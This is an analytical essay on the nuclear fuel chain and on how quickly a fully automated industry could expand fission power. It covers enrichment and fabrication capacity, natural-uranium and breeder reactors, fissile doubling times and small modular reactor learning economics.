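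A growing fleet needs enrichment for first cores as well as reloads. The association puts the average enrichment of a first core at 2.8 per cent. At that level, 80 tonnes of fuel for 1 GWe would take about 440 tonnes of natural uranium and 270,000 SWU, more than the association's estimate of 200,000 SWU. At 270,000 SWU per core, a fleet of 400 GWe would need 75 million SWU a year to double every three years, or 125 million to double every year. Existing plants could not supply either amount, even at the start.

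Recent expansions have taken between two and six years from decision to first output.

| Expansion | Added capacity (million SWU a year) | Decision announced | First output | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco, New Mexico, existing building | 0.7 | July 2023 | 2025 | 2027 |
| Urenco, Netherlands | 0.75 | December 2023 | about 2027 | |
| Orano, France | 2.5 | October 2023 | under construction in June 2026 | |
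| Centrus, Ohio | | September 2025 | 2029 | |
| Urenco, New Mexico, new plant | 2.1 | June 2026 | 2032 | 2036 |

The Orano extension will cost €1.7 billion, according to La Tribune's *Pascal Turbiaut (Directeur Orano Tricastin)* (2026). According to the 2023 forecast, CNNC's capacity in China will grow from 10 million SWU in 2025 to 17 million in 2030, a rate that would double it in six and a half years, while Rosatom's will stay at 27 million.

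Urenco's two projects in New Mexico show that enrichment capacity takes longer to add when it needs a new plant. *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that six of the eight new centrifuge banks in the existing building were running by October 2026. Construction of the new plant will not start until 2029, and the first output should follow three years later. Urenco's original plant there took about four years, from the start of construction in 2006 to the first enriched uranium in 2010, according to Power Magazine.

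In World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026), Urenco's chief commercial officer, Laurent Odeh, says that expanding enrichment is quicker than building a nuclear power plant because the company repeats the same module. Odeh is promoting the company's expansion, but the dates support his claim. He also recalls that in 2020 Urenco expected to be smaller by 2030 because there was too much capacity and prices were low. Slow growth in the past is therefore poor evidence of how fast a company could expand if it had to.

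Licensing also adds time. World Nuclear News' *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026) reports that the review of Orano's planned American plant will now last until June 2027 because the company asked for more time to answer the regulator's questions.

An enrichment plant can also start small. Each of the 24 banks in Urenco's new plant will provide about 87,500 SWU a year, so three could enrich a 1 GWe reactor's first core in about a year. The whole plant will need only 70 permanent workers, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity* (2026), but will be able to enrich the reloads for about 17 GWe of reactors. The expansion raises Urenco's investment at the site from $5 billion to $8 billion. If all the extra money is for the new plant, the enrichment capacity to supply each GWe of running reactors costs about $180 million, much less than the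 reactor itself.

Centrifuge production is harder to start from nothing. The American company Centrus restarted its centrifuge factory in Tennessee in December 2025 and shipped the first new machine ten months later, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026). It is spending $560 million to enlarge the factory so that it can make thousands of centrifuges. Even with a proven design and experienced staff, Centrus expects no new enrichment capacity until 2029. It has 17 major suppliers in at least 13 states, according to Centrus Energy's *America's Uranium Enrichment Company*.

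Governments and companies also keep centrifuge technology secret, because the same machines could enrich uranium for weapons. Urenco does not share it even with countries that host its plants. An automated industry could not expect to learn the technology from textbooks, as it might with steam turbines. It would have to grow out of an existing producer or take a long time to develop its own centrifuges. If it already had a working centrifuge factory, it could probably build each new enrichment plant in two to three years, about as long as robots would take to build a reactor.

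### Pellets, tubes and assemblies

At the fabrication plant, operators react the enriched hexafluoride with steam and hydrogen to make uranium dioxide powder. Machines press the powder into cylinders about a centimetre across. A furnace at around 1,750°C then hardens them into dense ceramic pellets, and grinders trim them to their exact size. Some pellets contain gadolinium, which absorbs neutrons while the fuel is new and is gradually used up.

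According to the World Nuclear Association, the core of an 1,100 MWe pressurised water reactor may hold 18 million pellets in more than 50,000 rods, grouped into 193 assemblies. A 1 GWe reactor therefore uses roughly four million pellets a year. Presses and furnaces can easily handle this many pellets, which are uniform enough to suit automation. Unlike most factories, the plant must limit how much enriched uranium it gathers in one place, and in what shape, to prevent an accidental chain reaction. Most fuel factories are designed for uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent.

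The tubes that hold the pellets, called cladding, must withstand years of hot water and radiation and absorb few neutrons. Manufacturers make them from zirconium with small amounts of metals such as tin, niobium, iron, chromium and nickel. Zirconium ore naturally contains hafnium, a chemically similar metal that absorbs neutrons strongly, so producers must remove it. Few other uses of zirconium require this step, so an ordinary metals industry would have little reason to own the equipment.

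The cladding for a first core weighs only about 20 tonnes, if each tube is about four metres long with a wall 0.6 millimetres thick. The tubes would stretch for 200 kilometres if laid end to end, and every metre has to be sound. Machines fill the tubes with pellets, add a spring to hold the stack in place, pump in helium under pressure and weld the ends shut. They then fix the rods in a framework of steel and zirconium, whose grids hold each rod firmly enough to stop vibration from wearing through it.

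Defective fuel rods are rare. Around 2006, about 14 rods per million leaked worldwide, and the American rate later fell to about one per million. An automated factory might do worse at first without ruining the reactor, since operators can leave a slightly leaking rod in place until the next refuelling. But a serious leak means shutting down to remove the assembly. If one rod in a thousand leaked, each core would contain about 50 leaking rods, and the industry would lose much of the steady output that makes fission attractive.

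Fuel fabrication has far more spare capacity than conversion or enrichment. The association lists 22 plants that make fuel for water-cooled reactors. Together they can make about 14,900 tonnes of assemblies a year, against demand of about 7,000. Seven of them have to buy their oxide powder, and total powder capacity is only about 12,500 tonnes a year. That still leaves a surplus of about 5,500 tonnes, which would be enough for the first cores of almost 70 GWe of reactors a year. Each factory's products fit only certain reactors, but that would matter less to an industry that copied one design.

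New factories take a few years to reach full output. A plant in Kazakhstan, which uses technology licensed from the French company Framatome to make fuel for Chinese reactors, started production in November 2021 and took three years to reach its planned 200 tonnes a year. That would be enough for the yearly reloads of 11 GWe of reactors, or for two or three first cores.

### Fuel for newer reactor designs

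More than half of the small reactors in development need HALEU, uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. Only Russia and China can produce it at scale, according to the World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)*, and only the Russian company Tenex sells it commercially. Tenex can no longer supply American customers, because the United States banned imports of Russian uranium in 2024.

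Centrus is the main Western producer of HALEU. Between October 2023 and June 2026, it made just over 1,900 kilograms, as uranium hexafluoride, at a demonstration plant in Ohio. It had hoped to make 900 kilograms a year, but a shortage of storage cylinders held back deliveries in 2024. The plant was still producing in October 2026, and Centrus expects its first additional capacity in 2029.

Other suppliers are further behind. Urenco is building a plant in England that should produce HALEU by 2031. General Matter, an American start-up, applied for an enrichment licence in September 2026 and intends to seek permission for HALEU in 2027. The US government is also diluting highly enriched uranium from its stocks, which should give about 3.1 tonnes of HALEU over two to four years. It hopes to obtain up to 22.8 tonnes more from used fuel.

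Supply at the lower end of the range is improving sooner. Urenco's New Mexico plant has filled its first cylinder with uranium enriched to between 5 and 10 per cent. World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026) describes this as the first commercial output of its kind in the Western world. Existing reactors can use this material to run longer between refuellings.

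Several reactor developers are waiting for HALEU. Centrus has contracts with X-energy, for its Xe-100 gas-cooled reactors, and with Radiant and Antares, which are developing much smaller reactors. World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026) reports that Centrus will also supply up to five of Oklo's Aurora plants, starting in 2029. TerraPower's Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor that received its construction permit in March 2026, also needs HALEU.

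Existing centrifuges can make HALEU, but the association blames the delay on a "chicken and egg" problem, in which enrichment companies will not build without firm orders and reactor developers struggle to sell reactors without a fuel supply. Fuel plants and transport also need stricter protection against theft and accidental chain reactions. The NRC has approved only one container design for moving commercial quantities of HALEU hexafluoride, and in 2026 it noted that nobody had made one. An automated industry could avoid some of these problems by enriching the uranium and making the fuel on the same site, or avoid all of them by building ordinary water-cooled reactors.

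X-energy's design also needs a different fuel, made of coated particles called TRISO. Each particle has a uranium kernel about half a millimetre across, surrounded by layers of carbon and silicon carbide that hold in radioactive material. In tests at two American laboratories, particles retained most of this material at temperatures up to about 1,800°C. Manufacturers set thousands of particles in graphite, as either blocks or billiard-ball-sized spheres called pebbles. The fuel needs no zirconium tubes, but it requires very pure graphite and a reliable way to coat billions of particles.

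The largest existing factory, at Baotou in China, makes 300,000 pebbles a year for a demonstration reactor. In the United States, BWXT delivered a full core of TRISO fuel for a military microreactor in late 2025. Framatome plans to start making particles in 2027, at first about two tonnes a year. X-energy began building a factory in Tennessee in November 2025, finished the building in September 2026 and expects to make fuel from early 2028, a little over two years after construction began.

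That factory is meant to make 700,000 pebbles a year, enough for up to 11 Xe-100s of about 80 MWe each. Each pebble contains around 15,000 particles, so the factory would have to coat some ten billion particles a year to fuel less than 1 GWe. A typical pebble contains about 9 grams of uranium. Even if all 1,900 kilograms of Centrus's product were uranium, it would fill only about 210,000 pebbles, less than four months of planned output.

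### How much of the fuel chain an industry could make itself

An ordinary first core for a 1 GWe reactor requires mainly about 440 tonnes of natural uranium, 210 tonnes of fluorine and 20 tonnes of zirconium. Together these weigh about 0.3 per cent as much as the steel and concrete in an older pressurised water reactor, so an industry that made everything except these materials would still reach about 99.7 per cent closure by mass.

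Counting by process gives a very different result. The table is a rough count that assumes the industry already makes its own chemicals, metals and coal-type power plants.

| Stage | Processes it would probably have | Processes it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Nitric acid, hydrogen, solvents, hydrogen fluoride | Uranium purification, fluorine gas, hexafluoride production |
| Enrichment | Electrical supplies, steel cylinders | Centrifuge manufacture, enrichment, treatment of depleted uranium |
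| Cladding | Alloying metals, vacuum melting | Hafnium removal, pure zirconium metal, fuel-grade tubes |
| Pellets | Presses, furnaces, grinders | Uranium oxide powder, pellets with neutron absorbers |
| Assemblies | Springs and steel fittings, helium, welding | Support grids, sealed fuel rods, final assembly and inspection |

On this count, the industry would have 14 of the 28 processes, so its closure by kind would be about 50 per cent. The figure depends on how finely one divides the work, since centrifuge manufacture alone could count as dozens of processes. Some entries in the middle column are also less certain than they look. Most helium comes from natural gas, for example, so an industry without gas wells would need another source.

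Imports could supply some of what the industry cannot yet make. A first core contains at most about 240 kilograms of gadolinium oxide, so a few tonnes would last a small fleet for years. With a stock of 1,000 tonnes of finished zirconium tubing, a fleet that started at 1 GWe and doubled every three years could double four or five times, which would give the industry more than a decade to learn to make its own tubing.

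Before a fully automated industry could make its own reactor cores, it would need a conversion plant with its own fluorine supply, a centrifuge factory, an enrichment plant, a zirconium plant that could remove hafnium, and a factory for fuel powder, pellets and assemblies. It would also need laboratories to check the uranium's enrichment, the purity of the metals and the soundness of the welds. It could store the depleted uranium and treat it later, but it would then have to make more fluorine.

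Robots could build most of these plants at the same time. Judging by recent projects, this would take two to four years if the industry already had complete designs and a working centrifuge factory. The first uranium would then have to pass through each plant in turn, which can take two to three years today, when much of the material waits in storage or in transit. Plants on a single site could probably do it in under a year. The first core made by the industry itself would therefore be ready about three to five years after work began. Until then, new reactors would have to start up on fuel from existing factories or a stockpile.

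## Reactors that need no enrichment and reactors that breed fuel

An industry that could not make centrifuges could still run reactors on natural uranium, as Canada, Britain and India have done. The fuel chain for such reactors needs several fewer plants. Breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they consume, could get far more energy from each tonne of uranium. But they need extra plants to recycle their fuel, and their fuel stock grows too slowly for an industry that doubles every few years.

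### Running on natural uranium

Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that it can sustain a chain reaction only if very few neutrons are wasted. The moderator, the material whose light atoms slow neutrons down in collisions, must therefore absorb few of them. The ordinary water in most reactors slows neutrons well, but its hydrogen absorbs so many that the reactor needs enriched fuel. The hydrogen in heavy water is deuterium, which already has an extra neutron and absorbs hundreds of times fewer neutrons. Pure graphite also absorbs few neutrons, but carbon atoms are heavier and slow them less at each collision, so a graphite reactor has to be very large.

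Heavy water takes a lot of energy to produce because only about one hydrogen atom in 6,500 is deuterium. CANDU, the Canadian heavy-water reactor design, needs about 700 tonnes of it per GWe. Large Canadian plants used roughly 25 gigajoules of heat and 700 kilowatt-hours of electricity to produce each kilogram. Assuming a power station could have turned a third of that heat into electricity, the total is equivalent to about 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram, or 2 billion kilowatt-hours for each new GWe. This is half the 1975 estimate of the energy needed to build an entire plant, and 150 times what centrifuges use to enrich a first core.

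Adding the heavy water raises the energy payback time from 0.6 to 0.9 years. If a reactor takes 62 months to build, the shortest possible doubling time rises from 1.6 to 1.9 years. These are modest increases in exchange for avoiding centrifuges, and a reactor loses only a little of its heavy water each year.

The heavy-water production plants could be a bigger obstacle. A large plant designed for 800 tonnes a year could supply a fleet of only about 5 GWe if the fleet doubled every three years. An industry with chemical works could build the towers, pumps and heat exchangers, but its first attempts might not work properly. Canada's plant at Glace Bay corroded so badly in the 1960s that engineers had to rebuild it, and it did not start production until 1976.

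Graphite takes much less energy to make. Wylfa, the last of Britain's Magnox stations, had about 3,700 tonnes in each 490 MWe reactor, or 7,600 tonnes per GWe. Manufacturers bake coke and pitch into blocks, then heat them electrically to nearly 3,000°C. At roughly 5 to 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the graphite for 1 GWe takes at most 80 million kilowatt-hours, about 2 per cent of the energy needed to build a plant.

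Each batch of graphite takes six months or more because the blocks must heat and cool slowly. Steelmakers use graphite electrodes in electric furnaces, so an industry that made its own steel might already have suitable kilns to make them. Reactor graphite would need purer raw materials, since even traces of boron absorb neutrons, and without oil refineries the industry would have to make its coke from coal tar.

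### How much uranium these reactors use

A tonne of natural uranium yields about 7,500 megawatt-days of heat in a CANDU and about 5,000 in a Magnox reactor. Magnox reactors use uranium metal fuel in magnesium alloy cans, cooled by carbon dioxide. The table assumes that both types turn 30 per cent of their heat into electricity and run at 84 per cent of capacity. The last two rows show how many times a fleet of 400 GWe could double on the 8.1 million tonnes of identified uranium.

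| | Light-water | Heavy-water (CANDU) | Graphite (Magnox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium for first core (tonnes per GWe) | 450 | 130 | 1,200 |
| Natural uranium per year (tonnes per GWe) | 170 | 135 | 200 |
| Doublings, one year each | 4.9 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Doublings, three years each | 4.2 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

Heavy-water reactors use about a fifth less uranium per year than light-water reactors, but a fast-growing fleet would gain more from their small first cores. Operators replace a little of the fuel every day while the reactor runs, so the core never has to hold a year or more of reserve fuel. If the fleet doubles every year, this allows one more doubling than light-water reactors would, as much as finding all the undiscovered uranium deposits would add. Magnox reactors allow about one fewer doubling because each needs so much uranium before it can start.

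Natural uranium also simplifies fuel production. A general industry would have to add 14 fuel-making processes for light-water reactors. A CANDU fleet does not need the ones for fluorine gas, uranium hexafluoride, centrifuges, enrichment, depleted uranium treatment or absorber pellets. It does need heavy-water production and equipment to keep the heavy water pure, which brings the total to about ten. It also still needs hafnium-free zirconium for the fuel cladding and for the tubes that run through the core.

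By the same rough count, Magnox fuel cuts the total to about six, because it needs neither zirconium nor oxide pellets. However, its magnesium cans corrode in storage ponds after use, which is partly why Britain reprocessed most of the fuel. Dry storage can avoid the problem.

Both designs can also avoid the heaviest forgings. A CANDU holds its pressurised coolant in several hundred narrow tubes instead of one thick vessel. Engineers adopted this layout in 1957, partly because no Canadian factory could make a large enough vessel. The last two Magnox stations used reinforced-concrete pressure vessels. An industry without a 14,000-tonne forging press could therefore build either type, although a CANDU would still need steam generators and coolant pumps.

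### Three countries that did it

Canada mined its own uranium and developed the CANDU without an enrichment plant. Pickering 1, near Toronto, began supplying the grid in 1971, about 58 months after construction started. A Canadian-led team later finished the first CANDU at Qinshan in China in 53 months. These times are close to those of the faster light-water projects, so heavy water does not in itself slow construction. Darlington, which Canada began in 1981, took much longer and went far over budget.

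Britain built even faster at first. The first reactor at Calder Hall took three years, from 1953 to 1956, though it was small and its main purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. Britain eventually built 26 Magnox reactors at 11 sites. The later ones were larger and took longer to build, with Wylfa taking about eight years. British firms could make nearly everything in these stations, but the country had to import its uranium.

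India came closest to building reactors in isolation. Canada helped with Rajasthan 1 but withdrew after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and most other countries refused to sell India nuclear equipment or fuel until 2008. Indian engineers completed Rajasthan 2 themselves, then copied and enlarged the design. Domestic suppliers' share of the work rose from a little over half at Rajasthan 1 to around 90 per cent by the end of the 1980s. India also built its own heavy-water plants, though several started years late. *Multiple milestones for India's nuclear projects* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the state-owned Nuclear Fuel Complex now makes steam generator tubes for India's latest reactors.

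India builds its own reactors, but not always quickly. Tarapur 4 reached the grid in 2005, a little over five years after construction began. Rajasthan 8, which uses a larger version of the design, achieved its first chain reaction on 30 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026). Its construction had begun more than fifteen years earlier. Three reactors of the same 700 MW design were already running by then, according to IANS's *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality* (2026).

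Reactors that need no enrichment still need uranium. Around 2008, Indian mines could not keep up with demand, and the country's reactors ran at only about half their capacity. All three countries also had large workforces and access to foreign science. Their experience shows that a mid-sized industrial economy can build almost all of a heavy-water or graphite reactor programme itself, but not how small such an economy could be.

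### How breeders make fuel

In any uranium reactor, some of the uranium-238, which makes up over 99 per cent of natural uranium, absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The breeding ratio is the amount of fissile material a reactor makes divided by the amount it uses up, and a reactor with a ratio above 1 is called a breeder. The ratio in an ordinary reactor is around 0.6, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors*.

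Most breeders have no moderator, so the neutrons stay fast. Fast neutrons are less likely to split an atom, so the fuel has to contain much more fissile material, but each fission releases more neutrons. Plutonium also gives about 25 per cent more neutrons per fission than uranium. Designers usually cool the core with liquid sodium, which barely slows the neutrons, and may surround it with a blanket of depleted uranium that captures neutrons leaking out.

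Since a breeder can eventually use most of the uranium-238, the association estimates that it gets about 60 times as much energy from uranium as a normal reactor. Each GWe of capacity would then need about 3 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 170. Depleted uranium already in storage could supply a large fleet of breeders for many years without any mining.

### How quickly the fuel stock can double

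A fleet of breeders can expand on its own fuel only as fast as it produces a surplus. Let *S* be the fissile material in a reactor and its fuel cycle, including spent fuel that is cooling or going through recycling, and *y* the surplus it makes each year. If the owner stores the surplus, the stock doubles after *S*/*y* years. If each year's surplus goes into new breeders that produce their own, the stock grows at a rate of *y*/*S*, and the fissile doubling time is

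ln 2 × *S*/*y*.

Russia's BN-800, an 864 MWe sodium-cooled reactor, provides a realistic value for *S*. The World Nuclear Association reports that its fuel cycle holds about 5 tonnes of plutonium, 3 in the core and 2 outside it. The surplus depends on how much fissile material the reactor uses. PRISM, a 311 MWe American design, would have a breeding ratio of 1.23 and a surplus of 57 kilograms a year, which implies that it would use about 250 kilograms a year. At the same rate per megawatt, a BN-800 would use 0.7 tonnes a year.

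The BN-800 could in principle reach a breeding ratio of 1.3. It would then gain 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21 tonnes of fissile material a year, and its fissile doubling time would be 0.69 × 5/0.21, or about 17 years. However, the 5 tonnes include forms of plutonium that do not split easily. If two-thirds of the total is fissile, the doubling time falls to 11 years.

The next table applies this calculation to other breeding ratios. It holds stock and fuel use at the BN-800's values, so it shows the effect of the ratio rather than a forecast for each design.

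| Breeding ratio | Example | Fissile doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | BREST-OD-300, nitride fuel | 66–99 |
| 1.1 | China's CFR-600, with oxide fuel | 33–50 |
| 1.16 | France's Phénix, oxide fuel, as measured | 21–31 |
| 1.23 | PRISM breeder version, metal fuel | 14–22 |
| 1.3 | BN-800 at its highest potential, oxide fuel | 11–17 |
| 1.45 | Early plan for Russia's BN-1200, nitride fuel | 7–11 |

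Published estimates fall in the lower part of this range. The European Nuclear Society's *doubling time* gives 8 to 20 years, depending on the design. Nave's *Fast Breeder Reactors* gives a design target of about ten years, based on a breeding ratio of 1.4, but reports that achieved ratios have been closer to 1.2.

Metal fuel generally breeds faster than oxide because it packs in more heavy atoms and has no oxygen to slow the neutrons, which is why India plans to change from oxide to metal in its later breeders. But metal melts at a lower temperature and swells more in use. In the table, the doubling times of the Phénix oxide core and the PRISM metal core differ by seven to nine years, but PRISM's fuel would stay in the reactor for about six years, so its actual fuel stock could be larger and its doubling time longer.

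In models of automated growth, industry doubles in one to two years, far less than any of these figures. A BN-800 would need a breeding ratio of 2.7 to 3.5 to double its fissile stock in two years. Each plutonium fission releases about three neutrons, and one must cause the next fission. The other two could make at most two new fissile atoms, so the ratio could hardly exceed 2 even if the coolant, steel and waste absorbed no neutrons. Even at a ratio of 2, a BN-800 would take three to five years to double its stock.

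Robots could also shorten the doubling time by reducing the stock of plutonium outside the reactor. Cutting the BN-800's 2 tonnes of external plutonium to zero would reduce the doubling time at a breeding ratio of 1.3 from 11–17 years to 7–10. But newly spent fuel gives off a lot of heat and has to cool before anyone handles it, and faster machines could do little to shorten that wait. The BN-1200's designers intend to leave spent fuel in the reactor vessel for two years.

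### Starting breeders with enriched uranium

New breeders can start on enriched uranium instead of plutonium from older breeders, so the fissile doubling time need not limit how fast they are built. Since 1980, Russia's BN-600 has run mainly on uranium enriched to between 17 and 26 per cent. An industry with enough enriched uranium could build breeders as fast as its factories allowed.

But starting a breeder on enriched uranium brings back the whole enrichment chain on a larger scale. A core with the same mass of fuel as the BN-800's, enriched to just under 20 per cent, would take about 670 tonnes of natural uranium and 650,000 SWU per GWe, compared with about 450 tonnes and 270,000 SWU for an ordinary first core. The breeder would also need reloads until its own recycled fuel was available, which could bring the total natural uranium to 1,100 tonnes per GWe. It would produce less surplus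 fuel until plutonium replaced the uranium-235.

Breeding would contribute little during rapid growth. With a breeding ratio of 1.3, a fleet's surplus could supply about a quarter of the fissile material for new reactors if the fleet doubled every three years, and less than a tenth if it doubled every year. Enriched uranium would have to supply the rest.

The benefit of breeders would come after growth stopped. The 8.1 million tonnes of identified uranium would be enough to start 7,000 to 12,000 GWe of breeders. That is four to five doublings from 400 GWe, about the same as with light-water reactors. The light-water fleet would soon run out of fuel, but breeders using 3 tonnes per GWe a year could run for more than 200 years on the uranium left over from enrichment and in their own spent fuel.

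### Breeders in operation and under construction

About 20 fast reactors, not all of them breeders, have operated for a total of more than 400 reactor-years since the 1950s. Some had serious trouble with sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. At Monju in Japan, about three tonnes of sodium leaked and caught fire in 1995, and the reactor stayed shut for almost 15 years.

Russia has the most successful programme. The BN-600 has supplied the grid for over 45 years, and the BN-800 started up in 2014. Neither now adds to Russia's fissile stock. The BN-800 has no breeding blanket, and Russia has run it with a breeding ratio below 1 to use up surplus weapons plutonium. It began with mostly uranium fuel because the plutonium fuel was late, and first had a full core of mixed uranium-plutonium oxide (MOX) in September 2022. Construction of the larger BN-1200 is due to start in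 2027. Its designers had planned a breeding ratio of 1.45 but now aim for about 1, with lower costs and greater safety.

BREST-OD-300, a 300 MWe Russian reactor cooled by molten lead, comes closest to a self-contained nuclear site. A fuel factory and a reprocessing plant will stand beside it, so its fuel can be recycled without leaving the site. Construction began in 2021 with operation planned for 2026, but World Nuclear News' *Key equipment installed in BREST-OD-300 turbine hall* (2026) reports that builders were still working on the turbine's foundation in October. With a breeding ratio of 1.05, the reactor would produce only slightly more fuel than it consumes.

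China has built breeders faster. The first CFR-600, a 600 MWe sodium-cooled reactor, reached the grid in early 2024, a little over six years after construction began in 2017. Zhang (2026) cites Chinese sources who say that the second began trial operation in autumn 2026, about six years after construction started (*China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*). China has not officially announced this, but thermal images from October are consistent with it.

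The first CFR-600 started on enriched uranium from Russia, and an industry source told Zhang that the second did too. In 2024 China finished a plant that can make 20 tonnes of MOX fuel a year, so it may use its own fuel for later reloads. Chinese planners have projected at least 200 GWe of fast reactors by 2050 and 1,400 GWe by 2100. At that rate capacity would double about every 18 years, which is within the usual range for breeding.

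India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, a 500 MWe plant at Kalpakkam, took much longer. Construction began in 2004 and operation was due in 2010, but the first chain reaction came on 6 April 2026. A minister blamed "first-of-a-kind technological issues", according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian fast breeder reactor*. IPFM, a group of experts who want to end the production of weapons-usable material, reports in *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) that the estimated cost has risen from 34.9 to 81.8 billion rupees. The plant to reprocess the reactor's fuel was due in 2014 and is now expected in December 2029.

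Russia, India and China each had the reactor ready before the plants that were supposed to recycle or make its plutonium fuel. An industry planning to grow on bred fuel would need those plants first, because each year of delay would leave more of its fissile material unused.

### Thorium

Thorium is about three times as common in the Earth's crust as uranium. It cannot sustain a chain reaction itself, but thorium-232 turns into fissile uranium-233 when it absorbs a neutron. A thorium reactor therefore needs plutonium or enriched uranium to start, and fuel recycling to use the uranium-233 it breeds.

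India has planned its nuclear programme around its large thorium reserves for decades. In the first stage, heavy-water reactors and some light-water reactors make plutonium. In the second, breeders produce more plutonium and make uranium-233 from thorium. In the third, advanced heavy-water reactors would get about two-thirds of their power from thorium. The Kalpakkam breeder begins the second stage, so the third is probably decades away.

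Thorium can also breed fuel with slow neutrons, but the surplus is small. An American test at Shippingport from 1977 to 1982 ended with about 1.4 per cent more fissile material than it started with. At that pace, a fleet would take around 250 years to double its fuel. China began operating an experimental reactor with molten-salt fuel in 2023 and has since added thorium to it, but it produces only 2 MW of heat. For rapid growth, thorium is a second resource after uranium and would be slower to get started.

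### The plants that recycling adds

A breeder fleet needs a reprocessing plant to recover useful material from spent fuel, a shielded factory to make that material into new fuel, a plant to turn the remaining waste into a stable solid, and somewhere to store it. These facilities replace uranium mining and enrichment only once the fleet no longer grows faster than it can breed fuel.

The BN-1200 would use only 8.7 tonnes of fuel a year, or about 7 tonnes per GWe, less than half as much as a light-water reactor. China's 20-tonne-a-year MOX plant could thus supply the reloads for nearly 3 GWe of similar reactors. The fuel is difficult to make because all the work has to take place behind thick walls.

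This suits machines better than people. The American EBR-II, a 20 MWe reactor, had its own recycling plant on site in the 1960s, and its operators later handled the fuel remotely at every stage. France reprocessed 25 tonnes of Phénix fuel and recycled some of the plutonium three times. Both programmes showed that the cycle works, but only on a very small scale and with skilled operators. Radiation also damages electronics, so the industry would need radiation-tolerant robots or a steady supply of replacements.

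Recycling fuel in ordinary reactors gives a much smaller gain. Reusing the plutonium and leftover uranium once can save at most about a quarter of the natural uranium, enough for 0.4 of a doubling. A fast-growing fleet would save even less, since most of its fuel would still be in use for the first time.

### Choosing a route

Reactors that run on natural uranium shorten the production chain because they need no enrichment. Heavy-water reactors are better for growth because they make the uranium supply go about twice as far, while graphite reactors suit an industry that has plenty of uranium and wants to add the fewest new processes. Breeder reactors extend the fuel supply but lengthen the production chain.

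| Route | Main fuel plants besides mines and mills | Natural uranium per GWe a year, once running |
|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Conversion, centrifuge factory, enrichment, fuel fabrication | 170 tonnes |
| Heavy-water | Uranium purification, heavy-water production, fuel fabrication | 135 tonnes |
| Breeders started on enriched uranium | All the light-water plants, plus reprocessing, shielded fabrication and waste treatment | About 3 tonnes |
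| Breeders started on plutonium from heavy-water reactors | All the heavy-water plants, plus reprocessing, shielded fabrication and waste treatment | About 3 tonnes |

Only the last route both avoids enrichment and extends the resource. India has chosen it, but it is slow because starting each breeder requires reprocessing so much spent fuel. A 1 GWe breeder and its fuel cycle need roughly 6 tonnes of plutonium, and spent heavy-water fuel contains a little under 0.4 per cent, so about 1,600 tonnes must be reprocessed. France's La Hague, one of the largest reprocessing plants in the world, is licensed for 1,700 tonnes a year, enough to start only about one such breeder annually.

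An industry cut off from centrifuge makers would therefore do best to power its growth with heavy-water reactors and store their spent fuel. If it built reprocessing plants before its uranium ran short, the plutonium from all 8.1 million tonnes of uranium could start about 5,000 GWe of breeders. That breeder fleet could run for centuries but would take a decade or more to double.

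## Small and factory-built reactors

Most of the reactors described so far are too big for a young industry. A cluster of factories that needs 20 MW has no use for a 1 GWe plant, and a plant that large would probably take two to three years from order to first power, even if robots built it. Developers of small modular reactors (SMRs), which produce up to about 300 MWe, and of microreactors, which produce up to roughly 20 MWe, hope to solve both problems by making reactors in factories. Nobody yet mass-produces power reactors for use on land, and the two small plants of new design that China and Russia finished in the past decade took nine and nearly thirteen years to build.

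### From construction project to product

Developers argue that reactors could be manufactured as products in a factory instead of being built as construction projects. In a factory, workers have fixed tools, shelter and room to move, and they do the same job on every unit. The idle hours in the American survey described earlier suggest that a lot of time could be saved.

Building reactors in a factory should also shorten the work on site. A crew can prepare the foundation and electrical connections while the factory makes the reactor. Radiant (2026), a Californian developer, says that its 1 MWe Kaleidos reactor needs "no major excavation, and no extensive on-site construction". The reactor fits in one shipping container. In August 2026 a truck carried the first one more than 1,000 miles to a test site in Idaho (World Nuclear News, *Kaleidos microreactor begins journey to Idaho*, 2026). Radiant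 plans to assemble its first commercial units at a new plant in California (World Nuclear News, *Radiant expands facilities to support microreactor deployment*, 2026).

Small reactors also give their makers more practice. An industry that builds 1 GWe of capacity as ten small reactors instead of one large one gets ten chances to improve. Economists describe the effect of practice with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total number built doubles. With a learning rate of 15 per cent, the second unit costs 85 per cent as much as the first, the fourth 72 per cent and the eighth 61 per cent.

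### How many units it takes to make up for lost size

The argument against small reactors is that large ones cost less per unit of power. Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026) points out that one control room, one security force and one turbine can serve a large output. Radiation shielding also has to be about as thick around a small core as around a large one.

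Engineers usually estimate this effect by assuming that a plant's cost is proportional to its capacity to the power of about 0.6. A plant with ten times the capacity then costs about four times as much. Let *R* be the large reactor's capacity divided by the small one's. The first small reactor then costs *R*^0.4 times as much per GWe as the large one, or about 2.5 times if *R* is 10.

Learning reduces the cost of the *N*th small reactor by a factor of *N*^*b*, where *b* is 0.152 for a learning rate of 10 per cent, 0.234 for 15 per cent and 0.322 for 20 per cent. The small reactor therefore matches the large one when

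*N* = *R*^(0.4/*b*).

The table compares four sizes with a 1,000 MWe reactor.

| Size | Cost per GWe of the first unit (large reactor = 1) | Units needed, 10% learning | Units needed, 15% learning | Units needed, 20% learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MWe | 1.6 | 24 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 MWe | 2.5 | 430 | 51 | 18 |
| 10 MWe | 6.3 | 180,000 | 2,600 | 310 |
| 1 MWe | 16 | 78 million | 130,000 | 5,300 |

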